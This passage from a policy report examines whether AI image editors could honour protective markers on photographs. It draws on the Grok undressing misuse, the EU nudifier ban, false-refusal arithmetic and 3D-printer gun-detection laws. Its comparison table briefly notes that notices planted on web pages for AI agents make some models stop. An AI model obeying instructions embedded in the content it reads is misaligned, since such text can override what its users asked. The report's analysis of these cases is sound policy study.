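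But the surge in misuse of Grok suggests that effort matters. Undressing sites had existed for years, yet misuse jumped after X put an editing button on other people's pictures. ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X from November to the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks or so around New Year. After the January restrictions, Grok appeared to stop complying, and the requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

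Some of those people may have moved to the websites, and others may have lost interest when the news coverage faded. Unlike the websites, X also let users post the result directly under the woman's own picture. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that convenience leads to misuse that wouldn't otherwise happen, and that removing that convenience prevents some of it.

The handcuffs picture is probably a better case for markers. Closed editors may have no other reason to refuse it, and there is no known industry of websites for making fake arrest pictures. The stranger could still use an open editor in his browser, but he would have to know such editors exist and look for one.

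### Hosting sites, app stores and payment firms

Several other companies can make abusive tools harder to find without markers. Payment firms seem to have the most influence over businesses that want to stay respectable. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that depict real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face removed only some of the models that Transformer reported to it for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

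Undressing sites are harder to cut off from payments. ISD found signs of Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, though it didn't check that the payments worked. When it looked more closely at 28 sites, it found card payments that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to identify the merchant.

Hosting sites could test image editors themselves instead of waiting for complaints. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these pictures. A host could similarly submit photographs carrying protective markers and delist any editor that processes them. This would affect casual users who try an open model in a browser, but not people who have already downloaded it.

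App stores have had mixed results in keeping out undressing apps. ISD easily found them in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. That month, beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reported on a study in which 109 of 155 face-swapping apps could make nude deepfakes. Many of them were advertised as harmless fun, so a search for suspicious words would miss them.

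### Laws against undressing tools

American law focuses on deepfake nudes after they are made. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a verified report (Indicator, *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). In Britain, the regulator Ofcom fined the operator of one undressing site £50,000 in 2025, but the fine was for failing to check visitors' ages (Biometric Update, *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*).

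The EU went further on 2 December 2026, when it banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026) reports that systems can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as refusal training and abuse detection, and that the maximum penalty is €35 million. The EU therefore expects developers to build in refusals, but the content of the picture triggers them rather than a protective marker.

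For sexual pictures, the ban protects people better than a marker would, because it requires the person's consent and a woman doesn't have to mark her photographs in advance. The ban doesn't cover the handcuffs picture, and it might not cover a bikini picture like many of Grok's.

On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. To avoid using a real person's photograph, he and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, and eight began undressing her without payment. The sites mainly relied on users to confirm, by ticking a box or dismissing a warning, that they had consent. It is too early to judge the law after one day, although the sites' operators had known about it for months.

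The ban is also hard to apply to open-weight models. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of these models, and want app stores, payment firms and web hosts to have duties of their own. A regulator can order a website to close or a store to remove an app. When somebody runs the model at home, there is no service to close, and the authorities have to find the person who made the picture. A 2024 EU directive requires member countries to criminalize creating and publishing sexually explicit fakes without consent, whichever model the person used.

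## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Companies have honoured some protective markers for decades and ignored others. The table compares nine cases and gives a rough estimate of how many products would have to honour each marker for it to give decent protection.

| Case | Who issues the marker | Who bears the cost | Law behind it | Easy to forge | Products needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
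| Banknote detection | A few dozen central banks and printing authorities | Central banks, and a few blocked designers | Counterfeiting is a crime; detection is voluntary | Rings yes, watermark probably not | Most copiers, printers and major image editors | Widespread; effect on counterfeiting unknown |
| Tracking dots | Printer makers | Makers, and customers' privacy | None known, but makers expected one | Probably | Nearly all colour laser printers | Widespread; police have used them |
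| Broadcast flag | Television stations | Makers and viewers | Yes, until a court struck it down | Yes | Every new receiver | Mandate never took effect |
| Claude's test string | Anyone who copied it | Claude's users | None | Yes | Claude only | Worked for some months; Anthropic dropped it |
| GuardDoor | Developer, at the owner's request | Developer and its customers | None | Yes, if the autoencoder is public | Every good image editor | No known adopter |
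| MIRAGE | Photograph's owner | Owner and the editors' users | None | Yes | None has to agree | Three editors refused most marked pictures; experts can undo it |
| X's Grok switch | Whoever uploads the picture | X and its paying users | None | Yes, by uploading someone else's picture | X and the Grok app | Blocks only edits requested in replies |
| Notices to AI agents | Anyone who can write on the page | Agents' users | Partly, through a site's terms | Yes | Every agent | Some models stop, others carry on |
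| AI training opt-out | Website owners | Developers, slightly | In the EU | Hard without control of the site | Every large crawler | Four large developers agreed in October 2026 |

How much a measure inconveniences paying customers explains these outcomes better than its legal backing does. Banknote detection, tracking dots and the training opt-out almost never interrupt a customer's work, and they are the three that large companies have accepted most widely. The broadcast flag had the strongest law behind it, but the mandate never took effect, while printer makers added tracking dots without any known law requiring them. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, though, and Microsoft's Media Center is an exception because it refused recordings that its own customers wanted.

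The markers are easy to forge in most of these cases, but how much that matters depends on what a forger can gain. A forged marker on a photograph would usually do little harm if AI models refused only to edit the picture. If they also refused to examine it, a dishonest driver could mark the photographs of his dented car to keep an insurer's software from checking them.

### Why banknotes were an easy case

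Central banks had an unusually easy case. Few institutions issue banknotes, hardly anyone has a lawful need for detailed copies, and nearly everybody condemns counterfeiting. All notes of a given design also look the same.

Photographs have billions of potential issuers, since anyone with a phone can take one. Most edits are lawful and routine, such as brightening faces, cropping out strangers and making birthday cards. Newspapers and satirists also alter pictures of people who would rather they didn't, which is often legal.

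It can also be hard to decide whose wishes count. Suppose a professional photographer took the wedding picture, owns the copyright and charges for retouching. He marks every file before he delivers it, and the woman then can't remove a blemish from her own face. An image editor has no good way to decide between them. Banknotes don't raise this problem, because only one institution issues each of them.

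A passport is much more like a banknote than a wedding snapshot is. It has one issuer, and forging it is already a crime. Few people have a lawful reason to alter the portrait page, so a marker in its artwork would cause few false refusals. New passports would replace unmarked ones within about ten years. If AI developers ever add a detector for protective markers, they seem more likely to start with identity documents than with personal photographs.

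### How much misuse a marker might block

The earlier estimate of what refusals in closed editors could prevent didn't allow for damage to the marker. With damage included, the share of attempts on marked photographs that the scheme blocks is

$$B = p \times s \times r$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that people make in participating products, $s$ is the share of those in which the marker survives until the upload, and $r$ is the share of the surviving cases that the product refuses. With invented figures of 60%, 80% and 90%,

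$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.43$$

If half of the people refused then succeed with another tool, the scheme prevents only about 22% of the misuse.

A better detector would add little, since raising $r$ to 100% would only lift the final figure from 22% to 24%. Raising $p$ from 60% to 80% would lift it to 29%, and probably higher, because people would have fewer other tools to try. A researcher who wants to protect photographs might therefore do more good by persuading the developer of another popular editing tool to take part.

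The survival rate could also be much lower than 80%. Only about a fifth of Chen and colleagues' StegaStamp triggers still worked after cropping and resizing. If the survival rate $s$ were 20%, the scheme would prevent about 5% of the misuse.

All these figures cover only marked photographs. If people had marked one in ten of the photographs that strangers try to misuse, the original 22% would shrink to about 2% of all misuse. A developer could reasonably ask whether that justifies the effort, but 22% is the relevant figure for a woman who marked her photograph.

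### How many refusals would be wrong

Suppose an editor receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 carry a marker, and the detector catches 900 of these. If it also reports a marker on 0.1% of the other 999,000 pictures, it wrongly refuses 999 of them. About 53% of its 1,899 refusals are then mistakes. These numbers are invented too, but the problem is a general one. If $q$ is the share of uploads that carry a marker and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of refusals that are wrong is

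$$\frac{(1-q)f}{qr + (1-q)f}$$

When $q$ is tiny, even a small false alarm rate $f$ produces a large share of mistakes. To cut that share to one in ten here, the developer would need an $f$ of about 0.01%.

The share of refusals that are mistakes is highest at the start, when hardly anyone has marked a picture. If 100,000 of the million uploads carried a marker, the detector would catch 90,000 of them and wrongly refuse 900 others, so only about 1% of refusals would be mistakes. But the editor would then refuse about one upload in eleven, which customers might dislike even more.

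Some refusals based on correct detections would also annoy people for no benefit. If 300 of the 900 marked pictures were uploaded by their owners, or by friends making edits the owners wouldn't mind, wrong refusals would rise to 1,299 out of 1,899, or 68%.

A longer watermark reduces false alarms but makes the marker more fragile. Suppose the detector looks for a code of $n$ bits (ones and zeros) and demands that all of them match. If an unmarked picture gives random bits, it matches by accident with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. But if each bit of a genuine marker has a 98% chance of surviving compression, all 20 survive only

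$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

of the time. The detector could tolerate a few wrong bits, but then more unmarked pictures would match by accident. A developer therefore can't choose the survival rate and the false alarm rate separately.

### Reasons to adopt and reasons to hold back

Scandals and regulators push companies to act, but mostly to add filters that check what a picture shows, as happened after the Grok scandal. Edits such as the handcuffs picture, where a marker would add the most protection, have caused much less public anger.

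Fear of liability could encourage companies to check for markers or discourage them from doing so. A company that ignored a clear refusal of consent might look worse in court than one that never received it. But a company that promises to check for markers gives the owner grounds for complaint every time its detector misses one.

The central banks, as trusted public bodies, succeeded by making a request. Prosecutors have recently tried the same approach with 3D printers, which build objects from layers of plastic or other material and can make gun parts. In March 2025, ABC7 New York reported that Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg had asked Creality and other manufacturers to make changes to stop the spread of homemade guns. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) describes a second attempt that June, when Bragg and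 19 others urged Creality, Bambu Lab and Flashforge to put blocking technology in every printer they sell in the United States.

The prosecutors asked Creality a second time because their first letter hadn't achieved what they wanted. The central banks had offered a finished detector, while the prosecutors, in their second letter, asked the companies to add blocking technology and requested a meeting. The second request may still succeed, but official standing alone doesn't seem to be enough.

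The main reason for a developer to hold back is that false refusals and ownership disputes would cost it money every day. Handling a disputed refusal could easily cost more in staff time than the customer paid for the edit. Sabotage is less of a concern with an image editor than it was with Claude.

Competition matters more, because a company that refuses alone loses customers to rivals. Companies can avoid this by acting together, as four did with the much cheaper training opt-out.

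For personal photographs, the reasons not to build in refusals look stronger. The drawbacks recur with every batch of uploads, while public pressure comes and goes, and a company can often relieve it with a content filter. A law could change that by applying to every company at once.

### Gun detection in 3D printers

In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to make 3D printers refuse to print gun parts. New York passed its law first, in May, as part of the state budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) describes software that must check every design file before printing and block any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The text also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material.

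New York's timetable is slow. A group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and state officials then have nine months to issue rules. The sales ban in New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) begins a year after the rules. Members of the gun industry who break it face a $5,000 penalty per product, and licensed gunsmiths can apply to buy a printer without the software. But if the experts conclude that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until they conclude that it is.

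California started with a much stricter bill. The June version, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have banned sales of printers without software to detect gun parts from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. The bill called for limits on both false alarms and missed gun parts. Any law on protective markers would need both kinds of limit too.

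The version that became law on 26 September dropped the fixed dates and the new crime. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), nothing happens unless ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible. Officials would then have two years to write rules, and the sales ban would begin a year after that. If ASTM published in June 2029, the ban might not start until 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, officials can stop checking. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reported that existing machines are exempt.

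The California State Assembly approved the final version of AB 2047 by 60 votes to 18 (LegiScan, *CA AB2047*, 2026). The trade site Fabbaloo doubted that ASTM would ever write the standard and argued that the law would be "effectively neutered" without it (*California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*).

### Shapes, markers and open firmware

Neither state's law relies on a protective marker. Someone who designs a printable gun has no reason to mark the file, so the software has to recognise the part by its shape. The general plan, as Lieb (2026) described it in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, is to compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. A manager at Physna, which develops such software, told Lieb that searching by shape was mature and ready for this use.

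Others in the industry are less confident. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supported the legislation but that "it's not going to work". Weinberg (2026), who has overseen trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, pointed out that a switch for a gun's safety catch looks much like a switch for a door. A small change to a file can also keep it from matching a list of known files without affecting how the printed part works.

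The printer receives very little information about the object. Software called a slicer divides the design into thin layers and turns them into a long list of movements for the nozzle. One simple rectangular part in EFF (2026) needed 173,490 lines of these instructions. Many printers lack the computing power to reconstruct a shape from such a list, so EFF expects manufacturers either to upload every job to an outside server or to check the design in the slicer. In the second case, the slicer would cryptographically sign the instructions it approved, and the printer would reject unsigned instructions.

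A marker on a photograph avoids most detection problems, because its designers can choose a signal that software finds easily. In another article, EFF (2026) similarly contrasted paper money, which has a highly specific design, with gun parts, where many different designs can serve the same function. Doubts about recognising guns are therefore weak evidence against protective markers.

The problem of products that people can modify does carry over. Weinberg attributes whatever success banknote detection has had in paper printers to the industry having few companies, which are hostile to customers who modify their machines. Desktop 3D printers descend from open-source designs, and most run on open-source software, so a single update could remove the check. Requiring signed instructions would make removal harder, but it would also tie owners to manufacturer-approved software. EFF worries about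 what happens to those owners if the manufacturer goes out of business.

An open-weight image model would be harder still to control, because an ordinary computer will run any program its owner installs, signed or not.

### Whether a law could reach AI editors

The two laws make it seem somewhat more likely that AI developers will be forced to build in refusals than it seemed after the broadcast flag failed. They show that elected legislators will order manufacturers to do this, even if they postpone the hard part. A legislature passing its own law also avoids the question of authority that defeated the FCC. A law in one large state might be enough, since EFF expects manufacturers to build printers that comply with New York's rules and sell the same machines everywhere. An AI developer might do the same with its image editor.

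Guns are an easier subject for legislators, though. According to federal figures Lieb cites, the number of privately made guns recovered in crimes and reported to the authorities rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't show how many came from 3D printers, but the problem is deadly and voters understand it. California had also already banned printing a gun without a licence, whereas most edits of other people's photographs are legal.

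That difference could matter in an American court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in its analysis that forcing manufacturers to include certain software might count as compelled speech, and that the law on this is unsettled. It cited a 2026 federal appeals ruling that treats computer code as inherently functional and protects it as speech only when someone shows that it expresses ideas. The ruling helps a state that wants to stop a machine from making a weapon. But a law that stops an image editor from altering a photograph would restrict pictures as well as code, and a satirist would have a good argument that his pictures express ideas.

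A feasibility condition like the ones in New York and California could also give AI companies a reason to delay. If the duty to honour markers began only when a standard was ready, companies helping to write it could put off the duty by never finishing the standard. The EU took the opposite risk with AI training by imposing the duty before anyone had agreed on the signals.

It is unclear whether any legislature is considering a bill that would make AI editors honour markers on photographs. The wording of such a bill would affect whether it covered developers who release open-weight models for free. California's ban applies to anyone who sells a printer, offers it for sale or transfers it "for consideration" (in return for something of value), so a rule copied from it would not cover a developer who gives the weights away. New York's ban applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer, and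 under a rule copied from that ban, a court might decide that a free download counts as delivery.
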